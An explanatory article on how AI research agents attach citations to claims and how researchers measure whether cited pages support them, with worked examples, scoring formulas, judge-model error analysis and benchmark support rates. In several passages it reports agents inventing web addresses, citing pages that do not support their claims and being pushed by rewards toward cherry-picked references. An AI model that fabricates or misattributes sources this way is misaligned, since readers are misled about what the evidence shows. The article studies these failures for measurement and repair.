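# How AI research agents check their claims against the sources they cite

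## What a research agent does, and what it means to check a claim

An AI research agent is a system in which a language model plans searches, reads the results and writes an answer or a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such systems under the name "deep research", and academic groups have built open ones. A user might ask whether a company's shares are worth their price, and the agent returns several pages with links after its factual sentences. Each link is a citation, which connects a sentence in the report to a source. Readers can use it to check the sentence, but it isn't evidence that any person or machine has already done so.

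### Origins

The practice grew out of attempts to keep language models from inventing facts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) combined a text generator with a search component over Wikipedia, which they had split into 21 million short passages. The system retrieved the passages closest to a question and used them to generate its answer. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) added browsing and references in *WebGPT*. They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to use a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, find phrases in a page, scroll and quote. The system saved each quotation with the page's title and domain name, and when browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations. A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022)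 introduced GopherCite, which put quotations in a special syntax so that a program could confirm they were verbatim. Human raters still had to judge whether the quotations supported the answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used a model to automate that judgment in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, was the first to score generated citations automatically.

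### From question to report

Current agents take the same basic steps as WebGPT, but as part of a longer task. For *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four commercial agents write equity reports, the documents in which analysts recommend buying or selling a company's shares. The paper describes the work as a loop of planning, searching, reading, extracting, synthesizing and verifying. According to its logs, OpenAI's agent planned by splitting the job into numerical tasks (past financial statements, forecasts, a valuation) and descriptive ones (the company's competitive position, its main risks), and listing the data each task needed, such as revenue or earnings per share. It then searched news, company filings and other pages for those data.

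A search often returns only snippets, short extracts from the documents it finds. An agent has to open the full page separately, and it can skip this step. Gao and colleagues met this problem early, because the models of 2023 could take in so little text at once. They replaced passages with snippets or summaries to fit more of them in. This shortened the passages about sixfold on one set of questions, but they called the result a lossy compression, so they gave the model a command to call up the full text of any passage it chose. Models can now take in far more text, but an extract can still leave out a sentence that would change its meaning.

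Research agents differ in when they start writing. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), describes two approaches. WebThinker searches in the middle of its reasoning and drafts as it goes, while TTD-DR starts with a rough draft of the whole report and keeps retrieving and revising until the draft is finished.

Larger systems divide the work among several models. An orchestrator directs the others and usually writes the final report, sometimes without seeing the pages it cites. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of where such systems go wrong, describes one report writer that worked from a plan, one-page notes from several researcher agents, and a numbered list of web addresses those agents had verified. The study's human annotators were warned that a sentence in the report might be based only on a title in that list.

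A trajectory is the full log of one run, including the agent's reasoning, searches, returned pages and final text. It is useful for finding out what the agent did, but less so for finding out why a given sentence is in the report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that such logs record queries, retrieved papers and executed code, but don't show which passage supports which claim.

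### Retrieval, citation and verification

Retrieval means finding a document and giving the model some or all of its text. Citation means linking a sentence to a source. Verification means comparing the sentence with the source's content, then keeping, changing or dropping the sentence based on the result. A report can have citations without having gone through all three steps.

A model that has been given a relevant document may still write a correct sentence from memory instead of using the document. On one standard set of questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built answered about 12% correctly when none of the passages it had retrieved contained the answer, though clues in the passages may explain some of those correct answers. Lewis and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without documents, which ruled out such clues. They gave the system's text generator the words "The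 Sun", and it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

Citations can also be added after the text is written. Gao and colleagues tested this as a baseline. A model answered from memory, and then a separate program found the passage that best matched each sentence and attached it as a citation. To a reader, these citations look the same as citations to sources the writer used.

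GopherCite shows that a system can do a lot of checking without verifying a claim. A program can confirm that a quotation matches the page word for word, but the quotation may still not support the sentence that cites it. Some agents also have a second model critique the draft. According to Rasheed and colleagues, this reviewer often has the same evidence as the writer. It can then confirm that the draft agrees with the notes without detecting errors in the notes themselves.

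Readers want to know whether a claim is true, but Nakano and colleagues had people grade WebGPT's answers on whether the cited sources supported them, because support is easier to judge. Claims may be technical, subjective or vague, which makes them hard to grade on their own. Comparing a claim with a few quotations is much easier, and graders agree with one another more often. Nakano and colleagues also warned that rewarding convincing references encourages a model to cherry-pick them, even when they misrepresent the balance of the evidence. In its public account of the project, OpenAI predicted that citing sources would eventually not be enough to evaluate accuracy.

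### Five questions about a cited claim

A reader who wants to check a cited claim can ask, in this order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it on the topic?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is the source itself right?
5. Does it agree with the records beneath it?

A record here is a primary document that holds the underlying facts, such as a ledger entry, a dataset or a formal decision.

One of the equity reports that Haque and colleagues collected stated that in February 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace practices and closed its investigation. The report cited the CMA's own web page on the case. This claim is short enough to take through the whole list. Newer models have since replaced the ones the study's agents ran on, but the mistake in the claim is instructive regardless of the model.

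**Existence.** A citation passes this check if the page exists and opens. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) automates the check with a program that requests the address and records 1 if it gets readable content and 0 if not. A 0 does not prove that the address was invented, because paywalls, timeouts and deleted pages can also produce a 0. Haque and colleagues investigated another citation, for the statement that Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys was worth about $35 billion. The link returned an error, so they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that it had never existed. The archive is incomplete, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The $35 billion figure was correct according to other sources, so a dead link does not show whether a claim is true or false.

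**Topic.** The CMA page is about the same investigation as the sentence. To check whether a page is on topic, Onweller and colleagues show up to 5,000 characters of it to a judge model, a language model that decides how a source bears on a claim. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the source supports the claim, because search already selects for pages on the same topic. Rasheed and colleagues explain that many retrieval systems rank documents by similarity of content, so a search for the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom brings up papers that mention both, including papers that found no such effect.

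**Support.** The cited page supports only part of the sentence, which says that the CMA accepted commitments and closed the investigation in February 2024. The page, the CMA's *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*, confirms the acceptance and the closure, but the date is wrong. The top entry in the case timetable, dated "3 November" with no year, records that the CMA published its commitments decision and closed the investigation. A checker could rule out February from that entry alone, but would have to read further down the page to find the year, 2023, beside the decision.

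February 2024 does appear on the page, but for a different event. On 5 February 2024 the CMA approved a firm called Alcis Advisers as the trustee that would monitor Amazon's compliance. The agent may have taken its month from there, though this is a guess, since Haque and colleagues label the error a hallucination and do not trace it. A crude check that searched the page for "February 2024" would have found it and passed the sentence. A checker, whether a person or a program, has to establish which event the date belongs to.

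A source supports a claim only when its text, read fairly, establishes the claim. Rashkin and colleagues formally defined this idea in 2023 as "attributable to an identified source", and *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers written by AI agents, credits them with showing that people can make such judgments reliably. The checker has to judge the claim without relying on their own knowledge. Another report in the collection put Amazon's shares outstanding at about 10.6 billion and cited an article that never mentions the number of shares. Haque and colleagues found evidence for the figure elsewhere, but the citation still fails. Onweller and colleagues likewise score a claim 0 whether the source contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain. An editor would need to repair these cases differently, by finding a better citation for the share count and correcting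 the date of the Amazon decision.

**Reliability of the source.** If the report had copied "3 November 2023" correctly, the CMA's web page would have supported the claim even if the page itself had been wrong. Ding and colleagues distinguish attribution (does the cited evidence support the claim?) from factuality (is the claim true?). In an early example, WebGPT was asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success. It answered that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought, and quoted an unreliable source that said so. OpenAI listed "What makes a source reliable?" among the difficult judgment calls in the project. Reliability is easier to judge in the Amazon case because the page comes from the authority that made the decision. However, the page is a summary compiled by someone at the CMA, and it leaves out a year where a reader would look for one. Ding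 and colleagues know of no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

The record behind the web page is the CMA's *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023). It is dated 3 November 2023 and confirms that the CMA accepted the commitments and closed the investigation. The web page and the decision agree, and the report is wrong according to both. Because both documents come from the CMA, their agreement is not independent corroboration in the usual sense, but the dated decision is about the most direct source a checker can find for the date of an official act.

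The word "closed" also needs qualifying. In its decision, the CMA made no finding on whether Amazon had broken the law. It kept the power to continue the investigation if circumstances changed materially, or if it suspected that Amazon had not kept to the commitments or that the information behind them was incomplete, false or misleading. These qualifications might matter more than the month to an investor reading the equity report.

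Checking the record here took one extra document, with a date on its cover. Other claims rest on several records that form a chain of evidence, meaning the linked facts that lead from records to a conclusion. The chain is complete when no needed link is missing. Records can also be hard to match to the claim. *Beyond fabrication* deals with scientific papers whose underlying records are thousands of machine-written result entries, many of which hold the same value for different quantities. A number from the paper may therefore appear in a dozen places. Most of the work is finding the entry the sentence refers to, which a checker must do before it can tell whether the number is right.

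## How a claim is tested against the page it cites

A person can check a citation by reading the sentence and the page side by side, but this is slow. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate of about 15 examples an hour, so a report with 300 claims would take 20 hours. Most studies therefore automate the work. A program splits the report into claims, decides which ones need a citation, matches citations to claims and fetches the pages. A judge model then compares each claim with its source, and the program adds up the verdicts. Each step can introduce errors that the agent that wrote the report didn't make.

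An invented report about a bridge will serve as an example. It has five sentences:

1. The Marden Bridge opened in 1931. *(Cites a county archive, which gives the date, and a news story about the bridge, which does not.)*
2. It carries 12,000 vehicles a day, twice as many as in 1990. *(Cites a recent traffic count of 12,000 and a 1990 count of 6,000.)*
3. Salt has weakened its cables. *(Cites an inspection report, which states that salt "may have" weakened them.)*
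4. The county will replace the cables in 2027. *(No citation.)*
5. The bridge will then be 96 years old. *(No citation.)*

### Splitting the report and matching the citations

Sentences are a convenient unit to check because a program can split text into them without a language model. But sentence 2 makes two claims, one about traffic today and one about the change since 1990, and a single verdict can't show which one the page doesn't support. *WebCiteS* (2024), a dataset of cited summaries of Chinese search results, still uses sentences because extracting smaller claims by hand would have cost more.

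In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract the claims. Models tend to skip material in the middle of a long document, so they gave the model the whole report but asked for claims from only a few sentences at a time. Experts had identified 728 claims by hand. With batches of five sentences, GPT-5-mini found about 93% of those that needed outside evidence, and GPT-4.1 found about 91%. Claims missed during extraction are never judged, so they can't lower the report's score.

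Some sentences don't need a citation, such as sentence 5, which only subtracts 1931 from 2027. For *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked annotators where each statement in a set of generated answers came from. About 87% drew on retrieved passages, and 9% followed from earlier statements in the answer, such as a calculation of the calories in an Oreo without its filling. Another 3% came from the model's own knowledge, and the rest repeated the user's question. The annotators rated citations only for statements based on retrieved passages. This rightly exempts sentence 5, but it also exempts facts the model recalled from memory, for which readers may most want a source.

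The program then has to match citations to claims. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser that Onweller and colleagues built applies it to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. Writers often use one reference for several sentences, but not always. If the link to the inspection report came after sentence 5 instead of sentence 3, the parser would attach it to sentences 3, 4 and 5. One weak citation would then count as three failures, and a page that covered all three sentences would count as three successes.

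Han and colleagues use a language model to decide which earlier sentences a given sentence depends on, and the sentence inherits their citations. Sentence 5 would inherit the archive page from sentence 1. That page confirms 1931 but not 2027, because sentence 4 has no citation to pass on. This method follows the logic of the text more closely, but if the model picks the wrong earlier sentence, the judge gets the wrong page.

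### Getting the source text

Paywalls, timeouts, deleted pages, bot filters and limits on how many requests the program can send may prevent it from fetching a page, though request limits affected fewer than 0.3% of the checks that Onweller and colleagues ran. A failed fetch does not show whether the page supports the claim.

Treating "not found" as "does not exist" can ruin a measurement. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic checker agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish invented citations from real ones missing from its databases. To address this, a language model with web search rechecked the 31,980 citations that the first checker had called fabricated or unverifiable. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares 13 tools that check whether references are real, and their false-alarm rates range from 4% to 70%.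 If 50 of 1,000 references were invented, a tool would wrongly flag from about 40 to more than 660 of the 950 genuine ones, depending on the tool.

A checker can also use the text saved in the agent's log instead of the live page. Fetching the page again shows what readers will find when they click, and it may give the judge sentences the agent never retrieved. But pages change, so the same report can get a different score a few months later. Saved text stays the same and shows what the agent retrieved. However, if the agent retrieved only a snippet, a claim can match the snippet and still misstate the page.

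*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tests a benchmark that relies on excerpts supplied by the agents. When an agent supplies only a title, the judge can award half credit. An agent that picks its excerpts well can score well even if the rest of the page contradicts them. Neither Hwang's team nor Onweller's scored the same reports against both the excerpts and the full pages, so their work doesn't show how much the choice matters. It is best to keep both the excerpt and the page. If a claim matches the saved excerpt but not the live page, the page has changed or the excerpt was misleading. If it matches neither, the writer probably made the mistake.

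The judge may also read only part of the page, in which case it could miss the year on the CMA's page about Amazon. When Han and colleagues gave their judge only the passages that seemed relevant instead of the full sources, its F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.85. F1 penalizes both false alarms and misses, and its maximum is 1. Shortening the sources also cut the cost from 1.5 cents to 0.4 cents a claim, which makes it attractive for long reports.

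### Asking the judge

Gao and colleagues used a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text entails another. Newer studies usually instruct a general language model to make the judgement. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sentence and a passage and asked it to label the support as full, partial or none. The instructions suggested putting "according to the citation" in front of the sentence and asking whether the result was accurate.

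A strict judge that sees one source at a time would reject both sources for Sentence 2, because the recent traffic count doesn't mention 1990 and the 1990 count doesn't mention today. Gao and colleagues avoid this by joining all the passages cited for a sentence before asking whether they support it. Thakur and colleagues had the judge read only the first cited passage, because people had to label the same material and the budget was too small to cover every citation.

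Sentence 3 is harder to check because the claim has the same subject and nearly the same words as the page but drops "may have". Li and colleagues give a similar example. A source describes someone who "seems to have been a Party leader who fell out of favor", and the claim calls him an important member who became a traitor. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim. Of the 321 errors they examined, 66% came from missing or misreading details of this kind. Another 27% arose because the annotators had read the whole page and the model had only an extract.

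### Adding up the verdicts

Two numbers usually summarize the result. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their cited sources, read together, support}}{\text{claims that need a citation}}$$

In the bridge report, sentences 1 to 4 need a citation. The sources support sentences 1 and 2, so recall is 2/4, or 0.5.

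Citation precision is the share of citations that bear on the claim they are attached to:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that contribute to supporting their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) explains how Gao and colleagues decide which citations contribute. All the sources cited for a sentence must together support it, and the citation must either support the sentence alone or be necessary for the others to support it. The archive page passes because it supports its sentence alone. Both traffic counts pass because removing either one leaves sentence 2 without full support. The news story fails because the archive page is enough without it, and the inspection report fails because sentence 3 is not fully supported. Three of the five citations pass, so precision is 0.6.

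Other studies use the same names for different calculations. Gao and colleagues average recall over every sentence, including ones like sentence 5. Thakur and colleagues give half a point for partial support, and Hwang and colleagues count a citation toward precision even if it only partially supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues judge each claim-citation pair separately. The table applies these choices to the bridge report, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and treats the lost hedge as partial support.

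| How the verdicts are counted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, claims that need a citation | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Recall, all sentences | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| Precision, full support required | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| Precision, partial support is enough | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| Weighted recall, first source only | (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 | 0.40 |
| Weighted precision, first source only | (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 | 0.67 |
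| Each claim–citation pair judged separately | 1/5 | 0.20 |

The same five sentences score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so a support rate means little without the rule behind it.

Researchers also disagree about what precision should penalize. According to *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), the rule from Gao and colleagues may be too hard on answers with extra citations. Xu and colleagues object that a partly supportive source gets zero even when no better one exists, as with the inspection report. They also object that a poor source can get full marks, and give the example of an answer about inertia that cites a science fiction film script when a physics book would be a better source. Their annotators therefore rated citations from 1 to 5 after reading everything the system had retrieved, including passages it didn't cite. This catches more problems, but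 it requires access to the agent's log.

### How far judges agree with people

Li and colleagues assembled two test sets, with 1,610 and 1,686 claims, each half supported and half unsupported. After training on the task, GPT-3.5 reached at best about 80% on an average of the F1 scores for the two classes. GPT-4 without special training did worse on the hardest questions, which came from experts in various fields. When it gave a verdict without reasoning first, it accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims and rejected only about a sixth of the supported ones. These models are long out of date, but later studies found that some of their successors also accept unsupported claims too readily.

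The largest human comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where Thakur and colleagues collected 6,742 human labels on answers from competing systems. GPT-4o chose the same one of three labels 56% of the time, and when it differed, its label was usually more generous. With half credit for partial support, the support rate for the same sentences and passages was 53% by the human labels and 64% by GPT-4o's. In another 4,165 cases, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may come from people deferring to the model.

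The human labels had errors too. Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess, from scratch, 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors. When the original assessors hadn't seen GPT-4o's labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had accepted sentences that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already knew the topic. Agreement with people is therefore an imperfect measure of a judge's accuracy, though it is usually the only one available.

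Scoring citations on a scale brings model ratings closer to human ratings. On a test set of 1,000 answers, Xu and colleagues' GPT-4o-based judge had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of individual statements, compared with 0.41 for an older entailment metric.

Hwang and colleagues tested a judge on reports from research agents. In their main study, experts chose which claims to check, and their choices often differed from the judge's. To compare verdicts on the same claims, the team gave 15 researchers a fixed set of 80 claims with their citations. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected. These figures imply that the judge's support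 rate was about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. Much of the disagreement came from one system, Elicit, whose claims the researchers found confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations.

Some newer judges are too strict instead. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares several judges with one annotator on 102 claims and finds agreement between 80% and 90%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a tougher standard for overstatement. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V4-Flash with two annotators on 70 pairs, each containing a clinical claim and a short verbatim quotation. The judge agreed with one annotator 91% of the time and the other 89%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and it gave the lower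 rating in every disagreement.

The same model did much worse as a judge in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), where it checked claims from research papers against a sheet of reported results. Two PhD students labeled 40 of the claims. One agreed with the judge on only 19 and the other on 21, though they agreed with each other on 30. The judge had marked 12 claims as overstated or contradicted, and the students did not both agree with it on any of them. The sample deliberately included many rare labels, so these figures don't measure the judge's overall accuracy. The task was also harder because the judge had to choose from five labels instead of three and find the relevant result in a longer text. A lost hedge like the one in sentence 3 seems especially hard to judge consistently.

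AI judges do best on simple questions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4 Pro to judge whether a report had adopted a particular false conclusion, and the model matched the human verdict on 99.7% of 300 reports. This result is little evidence of how well it would handle hundreds of small claims, each with its own source.

A second judge model is a weak substitute for human labels. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two judge models scored 9,226 claims and produced almost identical support rates, 51% and 52%. The paper concludes from this that there is no systematic bias, but both judges could be biased in the same direction, and they disagreed on a quarter of the individual claims. When Thakur and colleagues rechecked a sample of disagreements between GPT-4o and human assessors, a second language model agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the humans, so models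 may share mistakes.

### What judge error does to a support rate

The effect depends on two error rates. Let *s* be the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. If the true support rate is *T*, the measured rate *M* will on average be:

$$M = T \times s + (1 - T) \times f$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct items and 30% of incorrect ones. If this judge reads 1,000 claims, of which 500 have support, it accepts 450 of those and 150 of the others, so the measured support rate is 60% instead of 50%. If 900 of the claims had support, it would accept 810 of those and 30 of the others, and the measured rate would be 84% instead of 90%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 75%. The judge overstates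 an agent's rate below that point and understates it above. It also shrinks the differences between agents, so a true gap of 40 points is measured as 24.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around:

$$T = \frac{M - f}{s - f}$$

For a measured rate of 60%, this gives (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50%, the correct rate. But the error rates have to come from claims that people have labeled, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims in the human sample, the method Lee and colleagues describe gives a margin of about 9 points either way in this example, no matter how many claims the judge checks. With 40 of each, the margin is about 15 points. Hwang and colleagues had 80 claims in total, and Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate their judge.

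Comparing agents is riskier still, because the judge's error rates can differ between agents. Suppose that agent A's true support rate is 60% and agent B's is 55%, and that the judge accepts 90% of supported claims from both. The judge also accepts 30% of A's unsupported claims, which contain crude errors, and 50% of B's, whose errors are subtle, mostly dropped hedges. A's measured support rate is then 66% and B's is 72%, so B scores higher even though its true rate is lower.

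*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such differences, although for exam answers rather than citations. On biology questions, the difference between *s* and *f* for one judge was 0.09 when it graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. A correction that assumes the same error rates for both models can then rank the worse model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends labeling a sample of each model's output separately. The same biases can affect training, since some developers use citation scores as part of the reward, as in *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

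## How often the cited page supports the claim

Most citations from research agents lead to a real page on the right topic, but the page supports the claim much less often. Published support rates range from 17% to 94%, partly because agents differ and partly because researchers count different things. Nearly all of these rates are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Addresses that never existed

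Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often agents invent web addresses. They requested the addresses in the answers that ten models and agents gave to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks from 2025. When an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine. They classed it as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, because the page had once existed, and as made up if there was no copy.

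By this test, 3% to 13% of the addresses were made up, depending on the system, and 5% to 18% were either made up or no longer worked. Google's deep research agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of made-up addresses, at 13%. About 10% of the addresses from OpenAI's agent failed, but only 3.5% were made up. Rao and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, but some could be too high because the archive is incomplete.

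They also conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with simpler search (10.7% against 4.8%). But the figure for deep research agents pools two very different agents, and almost three quarters of the addresses came from Google's. OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than six of the eight simpler systems.

More recent chatbots seem to invent fewer addresses. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 prompts to models from the same four companies, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using similar categories, they found that 1% to 2% of cited addresses were made up. Everyday questions may be easier to source than research tasks, so the improvement may not be due entirely to newer models.

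Invented addresses are the easiest citation error to fix, because a program can detect them without understanding the text. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program called urlhealth, which labels an address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions, so each model could check its links, replace the bad ones and check again. The share of broken links fell from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% figure for GPT-5.1 may be too low, because a fuller breakdown in the same paper lists 1.8% of its addresses as probably invented.

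The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because websites blocked it. The method also depends on the model acting on the program's warnings. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, so a model could do well in this experiment by replacing a dead link with any live page.

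### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

In 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents with web search. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The table shows the share of citations that passed each check for eight of the 11 models that the paper classes as frontier models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
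|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claim they were cited for. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open models in the test had support rates of 24% to 51%, and they failed to produce a cited report on most questions.

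Onweller and colleagues suggest that citing more sources makes errors more likely, because the model has to keep more material separate. OpenAI's models cited the most and had support rates of only 39% to 59%. But these models differ from Anthropic's in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of citing more.

The test probably used fewer than the 130 questions the paper describes. The share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%. Several of these percentages are impossible with 130 questions, so each model may have answered only 30. Even so, the team tested 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 alone, and chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between 94% relevance and 48% support.

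Judge error is a bigger concern. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight judge models on the same three kinds of check. The best judge reached an F1 score of 0.91 on relevance, but none scored above 0.75 on support. The test set was deliberately hard, with only 18% of its claims supported, so judges may do better on ordinary reports. Still, the table's last column is probably less accurate than the one before it.

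### Does more searching reduce support?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. They capped tool calls, an agent's requests to outside programs such as a search engine, at seven levels from 2 to 150. The table shows how often the cited pages supported the claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
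| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The support rate fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, an average of about 42 points, which the paper reports as a percentage. Relative to their starting rates, GPT-5.4 fell by almost four fifths and Opus 4.6 by a little over a quarter. At every level, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models could still find good pages but mixed up the facts in them because of information overload.

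Part of the fall could also come from how much of each page the judge read. The paper gives no limit for the support check, but if it had the same limit as the relevance check, 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words), the judge would have rejected correct claims whose evidence came further down the page. Relevance would have stayed high, because the top of a page usually shows its topic. This would produce a decline only if the agents also cited longer pages, or passages further down, as they searched more. That is plausible, but it doesn't readily explain why GPT-5.4 fell so much further than Opus 4.6.

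Judging each citation separately could have had a similar effect. An agent that has made 150 tool calls has more pages to cite than one that has made two, so it can attach several to one sentence. If each page supports only a different part of the sentence, every citation would fail when judged alone.

The samples also look small. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations behind each result, but GPT-5.4's starting rate of 78.6% matches 11 out of 14. With so few citations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The final 16.7% matches 20 out of 120. If GPT-5.4 answered 30 questions in the main test, it averaged about 70 citation checks per report, so those 120 could have come from only two reports. One bad report might then account for much of the drop from 37% to 17%.

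The experiment therefore gives no sign that more searching improves support, and some evidence that it makes support worse. It doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether overload causes it. A better test would use more reports and have the judge read every page in full, along with the other pages cited for the same claim.

### Claims without citations

Onweller and colleagues scored only claims with citations, so an agent could score well by citing a few safe statements and leaving the rest of its report unsourced. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also covers uncited statements. It uses two grids for each report, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it, whether or not the statement cites them.

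Most of their eight measures come from these grids:

- **One-sided answer:** the answer to a debate question lacks points for one side.
- **Overconfident answer:** the answer is one-sided and written with the highest level of confidence.
- **Relevant statements:** the share of statements that address the question.
- **Uncited sources:** the share of listed sources that no statement cites.
- **Unsupported statements:** the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.
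- **Source necessity:** the share of listed sources that the report needs to support its statements.
- **Citation accuracy:** the share of citations whose source supports the statement.
- **Citation thoroughness:** of all the cases where a listed source supports a statement, the share that the report cites.

The last two measures have the same numerator:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

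$$\text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the statement}}{\text{all statement–source pairs with support}}$$

In the paper's worked example, a report has seven citations, and four of them point to a source that supports the statement, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Across all the report's statements and sources, there are ten pairs in which the source supports the statement, including some the report doesn't cite, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

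In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search and research systems. Of these, 168 were debate questions, often loaded ones such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 judged whether the cited pages supported the claims. On a sample of 100 checks, its verdicts correlated with human labels at 0.62, which the team calls moderate agreement. The team left out the pages that wouldn't open, about 15% of the total.

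The paper's summary puts citation accuracy at 40% to 80%. Among the deep research agents, GPT-5's was the most accurate, at 79%, followed by You.com's (72%), Microsoft's (62%) and Perplexity's (58%). Gemini's was the least accurate, at 50% in the results table but 40% in the text. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31%, below the range in the summary.

The rates of unsupported statements varied much more. They were 12.5% for GPT-5's agent, 54% for Gemini's, 75% for You.com's, 90% for Microsoft's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's agent attached only about one citation to every five statements, so its 58% accuracy applies to a small part of each report.

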